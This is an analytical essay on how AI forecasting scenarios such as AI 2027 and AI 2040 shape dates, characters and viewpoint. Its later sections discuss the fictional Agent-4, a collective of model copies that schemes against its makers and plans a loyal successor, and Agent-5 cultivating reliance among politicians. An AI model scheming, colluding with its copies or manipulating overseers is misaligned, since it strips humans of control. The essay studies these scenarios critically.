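Betting against every surprise also affects a story's dates. Lifland gave Filan the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who asks each month whether it will happen then will never include it, although it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. A writer who instead picks the single most likely month will choose the first, because the event can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened already. Neither method gives a sensible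 date. Lifland says the team tried to avoid the first mistake and probably didn't go far enough, though he worries that each odd event they added would have given critics another easy target.

### Dates chosen to suit the telling

The writers kept the date they inherited for *AI 2027*. In other cases they have openly said they chose the timing for the story's sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the Sable story close to the present mainly for ease of writing. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they explain that a later start would have forced them to invent technology for the intervening years, which would have made the story less plausible and distracted from the point. They add that they are uncertain whether such a situation will arise soon. Since they don't predict a year, they aren't changing a forecast to suit the story. But their explanation is on a question-and-answer page, and someone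 who knows only the story could reasonably conclude that they expect human extinction within a few years.

Anyone who writes a forecast as a story is under pressure to set the crisis early, because every year before it has to contain something. A forecaster who gives only a median can move it from 2027 to 2031 by changing one number. To set *AI 2027* at Lifland's median, the team would have needed roughly four more years of chapters in which AI systems improved, companies spent more, and the main events still hadn't begun. Those chapters would have been dull to write and even duller to read.

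A much larger adjustment comes at the end of *AI 2040*. In that plan, the United States and China use AI systems at about the level of top human geniuses to work out how to make AI reliably safe. Around 2040, once everybody is confident of the result, people give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep running day-to-day policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon after. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that this last step comes so quickly "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that long.

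Sixty years is a large change to make for the sake of narrative flow. The plan's serious reasons to hurry apply to the years before the handover. The agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties have. One side could have hidden a small share of its chips, about 1.5% by Alexander's estimate, and could use them to start its own intelligence explosion after something over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let almost anybody train a dangerous system. These risks are reasons to reach the handover within a decade or two. Alexander argues that going slowly is much less risky once trustworthy AI systems control the most dangerous levers, so he sees no comparable reason for superintelligence to arrive in 2040 too. The 2040 date lets the story show how things turn out, but a reader could mistake it for a recommended deadline.

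Alexander disclosed this on his blog when the plan launched. Some of his writing went into the plan, but he isn't listed as an author, and he says the post gives only his own opinion. The post is therefore good evidence of how someone who helped write the plan reads its ending, but weaker evidence that the whole team regards the date as arbitrary.

*AI 2027* makes a smaller adjustment. It leaves out OpenBrain's incremental releases, which makes progress look stepped, and discloses the omission in a numbered note to the chapter on early 2026. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 could double the pace of research and Agent-2 can triple it. Actual research would pass through the speeds in between without a newly named model at each one. Real systems are therefore likely to reach a given level between launches, and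 a month's difference from the story is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

Even without the note, the main text partly corrects this impression by showing an attentive reader that progress inside OpenBrain is nearly continuous. It calls "finishes training" a misnomer because companies keep updating their models, and in January 2027 OpenBrain changes Agent-2's weights every day.

### The year in the title

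Lifland thinks the date in the title of AI 2027 helped make people focus more than the team had expected on when AGI would arrive. He is partly pleased, because many came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which the team wanted to convey. Others fixed on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

News outlets also misreported the dates. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected to *Inc* reporting in a headline that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". Even in the story, humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030. Several papers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, had also compared the old modal year with a result from the team's new model, which used median values for its inputs, and reported the difference as a delay. The website's default result used Lifland's inputs, but the papers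 attributed it to Kokotajlo.

Like-for-like comparisons show a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 at publication to the end of 2030 in January 2026. His likeliest year moved less, and Lifland put it at around 2028 or 2029 when he spoke to Filan. When probability shifts to later years, the median moves later too, but the mode often stays roughly where it is. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines work, shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians drifting later during 2025 and then moving earlier in the first months of 2026. Forecasts on a website can be updated to reflect such changes, unlike a year in a title.

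The AI Futures Project accepts some responsibility for the confusion. It calls the comparison between mode and median wrong "but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference. Another commenter there thought it "very predictable" that the public would focus on the timeline, which seems right given that the project's title, *AI 2027*, names a year.

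There is still a reasonable case for the title. People who may have to prepare for a danger need to hear about the early dates as well as the even-odds date, since preparing three years too late could be much worse than preparing three years too soon. A one-in-five chance of losing control of AI by 2027 would deserve a loud warning. This reasoning supports the title as a warning, but *AI 2027* states that it is not an exhortation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. Readers who believed that statement had some excuse for treating the year in the title as the prediction.

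The title of *AI 2027* may soon cause its authors a bigger problem than misleading headlines. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving about 70–90% as fast as the story, so 2027 could well end before the events the story sets in that year have happened. Many people will then conclude that the forecast failed, including some who never learned that its lead author's median was 2028. The team still put a year in the title of its next scenario, *AI 2040*. In that scenario, 2040 is the date for both the handover and the intelligence explosion, though Alexander would be content to see them sixty years apart.

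## How companies, governments and AI systems become characters

Many companies, several governments and hundreds of AI models influence how AI develops, and no reader could follow them all through a story. Writers therefore keep the cast small and give each character a name and lasting aims, so that readers can see why an action in February leads to an event in October.

Most characters in *AI 2027* are composites, meaning invented companies or AI systems that each stand for several real ones. OpenBrain stands for the leading American AI companies, DeepCent for the leading Chinese ones, and the numbered Agents for the many models that a real company uses at once. Using a composite removes some claims from a forecast and adds others, which are easy to miss because they are implied by the character rather than argued for.

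### OpenBrain and its American rivals

*AI 2027* uses an invented company, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company". The invention also makes the forecast safer in one respect. A writer in April 2025 could easily have named the wrong leader for 2027, and "some American company leads" is more probable than "OpenAI leads".

When a scenario makes one company its main character, that company has to do everything. In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds the largest datacenters, trains the best model, works hardest at automating its own research, wins the military contract and loses its weights to Chinese spies. In reality, one company might have the most chips, another the best model and a third the contract. The description of OpenBrain is therefore also a prediction that all of this will be true of one company, which is less likely than any one part of it alone.

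A single company also has a single level of caution. In a note on how Agent-4 gets caught, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that OpenBrain's effort to detect a scheming AI is their best guess at what the leading company will do, and that the real effort could easily be much greater or smaller. If several companies are close to the frontier, a lot depends on the least careful of them. If three companies each had an independent 70% chance of catching such a system, the chance that all three would catch theirs would be only 34%.

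AI 2027 gives OpenBrain's American rivals little to do, even though together they have more computing power than OpenBrain does. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power for AI and all American companies together have 70%, which leaves the rivals with 50%. In July they release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby too late for rules to slow it down. In August the White House draws up a plan to take their datacenters and give them to OpenBrain.

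OpenBrain's American rivals stay behind because AI 2027 imagines them to be 3–9 months behind, an assumption that the main text introduces in parentheses. The story also contains a reason to doubt this assumption. OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Yet the story describes secrets reaching Beijing and none reaching the American rivals.

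### How far ahead is the leader?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of capability. In July 2026 it published how long each model had held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top score, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days. These short leads seem to be evidence against a story in which one company stays in front for two years.

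The count is of models, though, and several leaders lost their place to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI also appears to have held first place with four successive models from December 2025 to the end of the count. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which sounds like 17 changes of company.

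"3–9 months behind" describes how far a company trails the leader, not how long the leader has been ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so points can be roughly converted into months. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader when Epoch made its count, came out on 23 April 2026 and scored 161.3.

| Model | Company | Released | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Approximate months behind |
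|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April 2026 | 9.9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba (China) | 19 May 2026 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out, these American rivals were four or five months behind, well within the range that *AI 2027* assumes. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic had narrowed the gap to about a week's progress, far less than the uncertainty in either score. So the assumption fits a company that has just released a model but fits poorly over a whole year, and the plot depends on a lead that lasts.

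The numbers of months in the table may be too high. Epoch AI compared closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and found that the gap has averaged 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. At 15 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take more than six months.

A defender of the story can reply that an index of public models would miss most of OpenBrain's lead, because the company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house and in July 2027 sells only a smaller version of Agent-3. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same argument about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

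Companies do hold models back. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it ahead of a public release. Epoch's table lists an early version of this model without a score. For part of the spring, then, OpenAI led the public index while Anthropic had an unreleased model with no score on it.

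This gives the defender only limited support. If every company holds its best model back for about three months, the gaps between the hidden models are about the same as the gaps between the public ones. The leader's true advantage is larger than its public lead only if it holds back for longer than its rivals. Hidden models could just as easily mean that the public is wrong about which company is ahead.

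Settling whether OpenBrain is a fair simplification would require knowing when each company's internal models first reached a given score on the same tests, regardless of release date. Outside evaluators with access could record those dates and publish them later. The simplification would be fair if one company kept reaching each level at least three months before the next company, but not if the gaps were a few weeks and the order kept changing.

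Even that would test only the present. By August 2027 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times faster, so a two-month lead equals about four years of progress at the old speed. Someone could accept that the field was crowded in 2026 and still expect one company to pull away once AI does most of the research. Testing that expectation would mean checking whether leads get longer as companies automate more of their work.

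A scenario writer can also leave open how many actors lead in AI. The European think tank CFG built its set of five AI scenarios on two variables, one of which is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. This approach needs several stories where *AI 2027* uses one, but readers can see that the number of leaders is an assumption.

### DeepCent and the two governments

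Kokotajlo and Lifland think that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all have strong projects, and they invented DeepCent to avoid picking one. In the story, China starts to merge its AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026, so the stand-in for several companies comes to combine their work. Merging is reasonable for a country with only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and it also means the writers don't have to follow four or five Chinese companies.

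DeepCent starts about six months behind OpenBrain. By August 2027, six months after the theft of Agent-2, it is two months behind, and it stays two months behind through October. Yet in August, AI makes DeepCent's research only 10 times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. DeepCent has also just lost its last spy, and *AI 2027* calls the gap "more likely to lengthen than shorten". "Two months" may only be a round number, but the plot depends on the gap not growing, because the committee deciding whether to keep using Agent-4 would have an easier choice if DeepCent had slipped to four months behind.

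The governments in *AI 2027* disagree internally. An American official raises the idea of nationalising OpenBrain, and others call it premature. Chinese doves propose another attempt to steal the weights, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan. In October 2027 Congress issues subpoenas. For most of the year, though, these arguments end with a single leader making a decision. Divided governments often delay for years, or have one agency undo another's work, but *AI 2027* shows little of this.

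AI 2027 explains in a note that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. This is convincing if the important events take months and only a few dozen officials know about them, but much less so if the same events take five years. The early date also lets the story keep the same characters, since a crisis in 2031 would come after the 2028 presidential election and might require a different president.

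### From many copies to one Agent-4

Between 5 March and 23 April 2026, OpenAI released six models that appear in Epoch's table. The weakest, GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost 15 points less than the strongest, a difference of about a year's progress. *AI 2027* also includes small, cheap versions of the Agents, but the plot usually follows a single Agent. According to one of its notes, the "superhuman coder" of March 2027 is on average about eight copies of Agent-3 working together, some of which may be smaller or specialised models.

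In AI 2027, treating a group as a single character is harmless shorthand until September 2027, when Agent-4 becomes the antagonist. OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of it, each at about 50 times human speed. People inside the company start to talk about what "Agent-4" thinks, meaning all the copies together, and AI 2027 says in a note that it will do the same from then on.

Their main reason is that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation, and so have far fewer factions. They also argue that training leaves individual copies without any drive to preserve themselves, because OpenBrain shuts copies down all the time and a copy that resisted would disrupt the work. The collective does try to survive and grow, as corporations and bureaucracies do, because survival and growth help with almost any other aim.

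Copies of a model could plausibly share goals and work together, but that doesn't establish that they form one character with one plan. Two copies of the same chess program are identical, but when they play each other, each is built to make the other lose. Identical copies have a common aim only if training has rewarded them for a joint result. AI 2027 assumes that it has, since OpenBrain trains Agent-4 largely by setting huge teams of copies to work on long tasks together. A company that trained its models to compete or to check each other's work might get a much less united system.

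A common aim doesn't guarantee a common plan, and the best objections to assuming one come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own notes. They describe Agent-4's goals as a confusing mess of drives that it still has to sort out through "soul-searching". They estimate that its copies go through about a decade of history in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread and mutate. For its successor, Agent-5, six months amount to about a century, in which institutions could rise and fall and new ideologies could form. They also say that medium-sized groups within Agent-4, which would be called factions in a human organisation, try to preserve themselves and expand their influence.

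AI 2027 could still be right, since frequent retraining might pull the copies back together faster than their experiences drive them apart. But no such collective exists to study, and the main text describes Agent-4's plan to make its successor loyal to itself without specifying which of those drives "itself" refers to. A single schemer is easier to write than 300,000 copies that only partly agree, and readers already know the role of the trusted adviser who secretly serves himself. According to the notes, Agent-4 might quite plausibly care about human welfare to some extent, which would make it a less clear-cut villain and might change how the story ends. Agent-4's Chinese counterpart may have different goals too, but the scenario leaves these out because they "didn't seem important".

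A future without a single AI antagonist could still be dangerous. If Agent-4 had factions, one might warn the humans or bargain with them, but several might also pursue harmful aims separately, which could be harder to detect than one plot. In the story, Agent-3 isn't scheming against anyone, but its habit of producing whatever looks good makes it a poor judge of whether Agent-4 is trustworthy. A company could lose control of many systems like Agent-3 even if none of them had a plan.

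Researchers could test parts of the claim now. They could run many copies of a model for weeks with separate memories, give some of them evidence that others were sabotaging the work, and measure how often they reported it. If the copies kept covering for each other as their histories diverged, the case for treating them as one actor would be much stronger.

### The wise America of Plan A

*AI 2040* has a hero, the United States, in place of the villain in *AI 2027*. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the United States in Plan A is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat". It makes only good choices, while every other country acts as it naturally would, which includes working against America when it has a reason to.

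This would be a large distortion in a forecast, but it is legitimate in a recommendation, because the plan is written to persuade the American government. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes tablets describes what happens if the patient takes them, without first estimating how many patients forget. In the proceedings of a workshop on AI, RAND (2025) describes an established method of this kind called "backcasting", in which participants imagine that they are already in a desired future and then describe pathways that could lead to it. RAND calls the method "explicitly normative", meaning that it concerns what should happen.

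The difference is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that AI turns out well with a probability of 60% if America follows the plan and 20% if it doesn't, and that there is a 5% chance that it will:

P(good outcome) = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.22

The 60% matters to a president deciding whether to adopt the plan, but someone who wants to know how the future will probably go needs the 22%. A story that shows only the first case would badly mislead them. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project also makes an ordinary forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The story's assumption that America acts wisely doesn't distort that date.

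The team thinks the plan is "plausible enough to aim for", which is a claim about the real America and can be wrong. "America" here is another composite, made up of presidents, Congress, the courts, the companies and the voters, who together have to keep choosing well until 2040, through the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each of twelve years had an independent 95% chance of passing without a serious mistake, the chance of getting through all twelve without one would be 54%. A reader judging the plan would want to know which mistakes it could withstand.

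A commenter on the project's announcement of Plan A thinks politics is the plan's weakest part. He writes that it assumes leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also notes that it omits an obvious alternative, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Legal powers for this exist and the companies are unpopular, so candidates competing to look tough on AI might well prefer it. In Plan A, existing companies keep training the models under supervision.

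China's behaviour is supposed to be realistic, and Alexander writes that the team put a lot of work into justifying it. China shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so it would be better off with an enforced tie. Another commenter, replying to the AI Futures Project, argues that China would gain by signing and then running a secret AI project, because the agreement slows America down whether or not the project succeeds. The team gives such a project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. The commenter is right that this doesn't follow if slowing America is a goal in itself. But slowing America would also give China another reason to sign, and Alexander says the plan already allows for China hiding as many chips as it can.

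Making one country wise and leaving the others as they are creates a more awkward problem, because how China naturally behaves depends on what it expects America to do. Alexander himself says the nuclear agreement with Iran "barely made it two years", and a realistic Chinese government would remember that. The team responds by designing an agreement that needs no trust, in which each side inspects the other's datacenters. Inspections can show China that America is complying this year, but China still can't know who will win the next American election.

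## Why events are told from inside the laboratory

After choosing the characters, a writer has to decide whose point of view to show events from. The French literary theorist Gérard Genette called this focalisation, a term he introduced to distinguish who sees a story's events from who tells the story. A narrator can know more than any character, know only what one character knows, or report only what an onlooker could see and hear.

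The narrator of *AI 2027* knows more than any character. Readers learn what Chinese spies are planning, what worries the American president and what goals Agent-4 has. But nearly all of this inside knowledge concerns OpenBrain, its AI systems and the leaders of two governments. The scenario describes everyone else only from the outside.

### Who has thoughts and who has an approval rating

In June 2027, OpenBrain's best researchers work longer and longer hours because they know these are the last few months in which their labour will matter. The president is used to flatterers who later betray him, and in August he worries that AI systems could be doing the same. China's General Secretary has long dreamed of a country built on manufacturing and distrusts software companies. Agent-4 finds most rules annoying, much as a profit-minded chief executive does.

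Ordinary people appear mostly as statistics, and nobody who has lost a job to AI gets as much attention as the president. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of the public approves of OpenBrain and 60% disapproves, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. In October, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem.

The narrator reports no effect from the march in Washington. But in October 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and then backs off after intense protests by the company's employees.

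The table shows how the story of *AI 2027* narrows over the 15 dated chapters before its two endings. It assigns each chapter to the setting with the most paragraphs, leaving out notes, charts and expandable boxes.

| Main setting | Chapters in 2025–2026 | Chapters in January–October 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| American or Chinese leadership | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 1 | 3 |

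The October 2027 chapter is the hardest to place, because it moves from newspaper readers to the White House and then to the joint committee. Even if we put it in the bottom row, only two of the ten chapters set in 2027 would be mainly about everyone else. The other is the July chapter, in which OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini.

The narrator follows few people partly because few people in the story know what is going on. In January 2027, OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to a "silo" of about 250 people. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of them includes 200 people from OpenBrain, of whom 140 work on making AI more capable and 10 on alignment. It also includes 50 officials from the White House, the defence and energy departments, and two agencies for AI safety and cybersecurity. There are no legislators, judges or allied governments on the list, but there are several Chinese spies,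 through whom the Chinese government learns more about Agent-2 than Congress does.

OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI testing institute before deploying them, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the agreement doesn't cover its internal models and Britain is left out. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

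### What readers know and the committee doesn't

In September 2027 the narrator tells readers outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers have only warning signs from tests that sometimes raise false alarms, and the committee must base its decision on that evidence.

Suppose that, before the tests, the committee would have put the chance that Agent-4 was scheming at 30%. Suppose also that the tests raise this many red flags for 90% of scheming systems and for 40% of honest ones. All three numbers are invented. The chance that Agent-4 is scheming, given the red flags, is then:

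P(scheming | red flags) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49

The committee would see roughly even odds that the problem is real, but readers already know that it is. In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the narrator immediately confirms that the problem was real and that the fixes failed, which makes the vote look like a plain blunder.

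It may well have been a warning, since even odds that a superhuman AI is working against its makers are a very good reason to stop using it. But the story doesn't convey well how such a warning would feel to the people receiving it, who would have no narrator to tell them which alarms were false and might already have been through several false ones.

### Why the writers stayed inside

The best reason for setting the story in a laboratory is that its authors expect the decisive events to happen there. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains that AI systems could improve themselves to superintelligence inside a datacenter, without first running into obstacles such as regulations or the time needed to build factories. He expects the companies to release few models during this period, because they would rather spend their resources on going faster. The result would be a datacenter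 full of superintelligences in a world "which is otherwise unchanged".

If Alexander is right, a story set in a hospital or a school would leave out the cause of everything that followed. The laboratory viewpoint then comes from a belief about how AI will develop and has little to do with the needs of storytelling. But a reader who doubts that belief has no reason to accept the viewpoint.

The authors' experience also favoured telling events from inside the laboratory. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo to its policy team about a year after his 2021 post, and the job limited what he could say in public about the future. He told Sun that he wrote an unpublished scenario while there, and that writing it made him realise that when one company pulls ahead, the companies behind it suddenly have a reason to demand regulation. In *AI 2027*, this happens in July 2027. The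 prediction is shrewd, but it makes rival companies the first in the story to push seriously for rules, ahead of voters, unions and legislators.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the hundred or so people who commented on the draft included congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks. But the team studied politics much less than technology. It published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, security and AI goals, and nothing similar on politics. When Sun asked how the team had modelled political events, Kokotajlo said they had asked people what was likely, found that nobody knew, and "just picked the best guess and ran with that". He described the assumption that there would be no meaningful regulation of AI as reading the tea leaves. Writers will naturally set more scenes in a subject they have modelled in detail than in one where they are guessing.

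A harsher view is that Kokotajlo took OpenAI's assumptions with him when he left. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong post, calls his disagreement with the company relatively minor and says that from further away it looks like jockeying over OpenAI's bureaucracy. This goes too far, because the disagreement is about whether the company's product is likely to kill everyone. Still, Kokotajlo and OpenAI agree that a few laboratories are about to decide the future, and that assumption determines the scenario's viewpoint.

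The role-played exercises may have reinforced this viewpoint, because a game for about a dozen people suits actors who can make a decision and carry it out. One player can speak for a president much more easily than for 300 million citizens. In the game that produced the AI-designed lie detector, the president then tested his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Everyone involved was at or near the top of a government, though this is only one example.

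The next scenarios may also be told from inside the laboratory. When Sun asked Kokotajlo who he would most like to see write them, especially where his team lacked knowledge, he replied, "Mostly people at AI companies." He said that a great many of them expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy making it happen to write about it.

Employees know things about unreleased systems that nobody else can. But people who think AI is about to transform the world are more likely to take a job at an AI company and to stay in it, so agreement among employees is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kokotajlo doesn't want only laboratory stories. He praised Rudolf Laine's scenario *The History of the Future* and listed "life for ordinary people" among the things it covers. He said he would mark down for plausibility a contest entry in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance.

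### When the narrator claims to be an insider

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, makes his own position part of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long first-person essay that The Star describes as widely read in policy circles. Near the start, he claims that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understand what is coming, and he counts himself among them. That group is about the same size as the silo in *AI 2027*.

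A claim like this can make readers too trusting, since they can't check what Aschenbrenner saw or heard at work. But they can at least see that he is making it, and because they know where he used to work, they can discount what he says accordingly.

The introduction to *AI 2027* lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, but the story's narrator describes everything in the same confident voice. A reader can't tell from the prose whether a detail about OpenBrain's internal politics comes from something Kokotajlo saw at OpenAI, from a wargame, or from someone's imagination. The notes sometimes identify the source, but much more often for technical claims than for descriptions of how people at the company behave.

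### What the laboratory depends on

Telling events from inside the laboratory mostly affects what the writers include and how much weight they give it. No statement by the writers shows that they privately expected customers or legislatures to matter more than they do in the story, so these choices aren't clear cases of claims altered to suit the story. The choices can still mislead readers.

Readers never see a manager decide to adopt AI, for example. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and by October AI has taken over a quarter of 2024's remote jobs, so employers must have reorganised a great deal of work in about a year. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, objects to this in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica Dai. She says companies consist of people making decisions,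 and they don't replace their staff en masse as soon as research suggests that an AI is capable enough.

*AI 2027* allows for slow organisations. The Department of Defense takes a long time to integrate OpenBrain's systems because of its bureaucracy and procurement rules. A defender of the scenario could also argue that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay Agent-4, because OpenBrain uses its AI systems for its own research.

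That reply underestimates how much a laboratory needs the outside world. According to a panel of figures in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing alone. Investors have to cover the difference, and they will do so only while they believe that customers are coming. OpenBrain also needs 6 gigawatts of electricity at peak, so it depends on power companies and on whoever approves new power lines. More than 80% of American AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. A year of disappointing sales or a long fight over a power line could slow the company down even if no one involved had heard of Agent-4. *AI 2027* includes all these figures, but its narrator never tells the story from the position of a customer, a lender or a power company.

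Slower adoption would also change the politics. If AI had taken fewer jobs by October 2027, fewer people would be angry about it, and the leaked memo might cause less of an uproar. So although slower adoption could make OpenBrain poorer, it could also leave the company freer to do as it likes.

### Legislatures, courts and surprises

State legislatures have even less power in the story than Congress and the courts, which Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss as too slow and too far out of the loop. Their note mentions state laws only as something the White House could override as a favour to OpenBrain.

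Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027 as part of its investigation of OpenBrain, but *AI 2027* doesn't report the results. By December, in the race ending, the most powerful members of Congress can talk directly to Agent-5, OpenBrain's AI system, and have come to rely on it. Agent-5 is so engaging that nearly everyone with access uses it for hours every day, and it has begun to broker favours between politicians.

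Slowness is a good reason to expect Congress and the courts to fail, but not knowing what happens inside the companies is a weaker one, because a judge can order a company to preserve its records or stop using certain data without knowing what its best model can do. One way to test the insider view is to look at what causes real delays. If a court, a state legislature or a loss of customers held up a leading company's best system for several months, the story would be missing an important kind of actor. If significant delays came only from the companies themselves or the White House, the story's narrow viewpoint would look justified.

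Many of the events most likely to disrupt a laboratory's plans also begin outside it. MIRI lists a major terrorist attack, a superpower starting a war with its neighbour, and Congress passing "insane regulations". Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed AI up, but MIRI argues that others could slow it down much more. A narrator who stays inside the laboratory tends to leave out the events that cause delay, so the viewpoint and the early date support each other.

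### Can anyone outside change the ending?

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Huang posted a criticism that Dai quotes at the start of their conversation. Huang thought the authors' credentials and the highly specific story made the future look inevitable, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI. *AI 2027* does say that its authors hope this future won't happen, but she pointed out that the statement is in a footnote. She asked why, if they meant it, they didn't draw attention to the places where people could change the course of events.

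Huang and Dai particularly dislike how the story reaches its endings. A committee votes 6–4, and the result determines whether humanity dies out or spreads across the galaxy. Huang finds it a bleak message that two people changing their minds could decide the fate of the universe. Dai wishes the story had explained, at each turning point, what a government, a company or somebody else could have done differently.

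People outside the room can still influence a small committee's vote. Suppose a slowdown requires votes from at least six of the ten members, and each decides independently. If each has a 40% chance of voting to slow down, the chance of a slowdown is about 17%. If public pressure, better evidence or different appointments raise each member's chance to 60%, the chance of a slowdown rises to about 63%. Real committee members influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a moderate change in ten people's opinions could have a large effect on the outcome.

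In the race ending, public pressure has little effect. In November 2027, China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race goes on. A president might do this, but the narrator doesn't mention any political consequences of ignoring the majority a year before an election.

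Kokotajlo replied to Huang online. According to Huang's summary in the podcast, he said that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted that it had that much influence. The team planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which he thought would make more sense to people who had first seen where the world was heading. He also wanted a broad public conversation instead of trying to get a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought that Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence, and that the team could have waited and published everything together.

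The recommendations came fifteen months later, in *AI 2040*. Until then, readers had a detailed account of the danger and very little advice. Huang says a friend who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging. That is only one reader, but someone already working on the problem should have found it easier than most to see what to do next.

The story contains points where outsiders could intervene, though the narrator doesn't label them. If Britain's agreement with OpenBrain had covered models the company uses internally, the British government would have learned about Agent-3 in the spring. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers, and a legislature could protect these employees in advance. Congress could insist on seats on the committee. A legislature or government could take each of these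 measures before 2027 without anyone understanding how Agent-4 works. Dai acknowledges that the scenario has "some hidden decision points", and says that a long story at least shows a path to its outcome, unlike a bare yes-or-no prediction.

Kokotajlo takes one version of the self-fulfilling prophecy seriously. He told Sun that AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money, or cite its Chinese rival as an excuse to cut corners on safety, and that this keeps him up at night a bit. He thinks they would find another excuse if they didn't have this one, and that warning the public is worth the risk. *se gyges response to ai 2027* claims that people have broadly taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and cites an interview in which Vice President Vance mentions having read it. One interview can't show how most readers took it. But telling events from inside the laboratory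 would encourage that reading, since the characters there keep hearing that China is two months behind, and no character outside argues back at any length.

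## Escalation, turning points and endings

A writer who tells a story from inside a laboratory has to choose which days to describe. On most days at a real company, little changes. A training run disappoints, somebody fixes it, and a meeting ends without a decision. Stories rarely include such days because a story escalates through events that raise the stakes, and delays, repairs and partial failures seldom do. A turning point reduces a process that involved many people over many months to one decision. Closure means settling the questions the story has raised, so the writer has to describe a final state, even if the most likely outcome is that things stay unsettled for decades.

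### Rising stakes

The escalation in *AI 2027* is easiest to see in how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. No major training run fails. Most of the failures are attempts to slow somebody else down. American cyberattacks do DeepCent no serious damage, and OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation too late. OpenBrain takes its one large step backwards in the slowdown ending, when it chooses to replace a system that speeds up research 70 times with a safer one that speeds it up 20 times.

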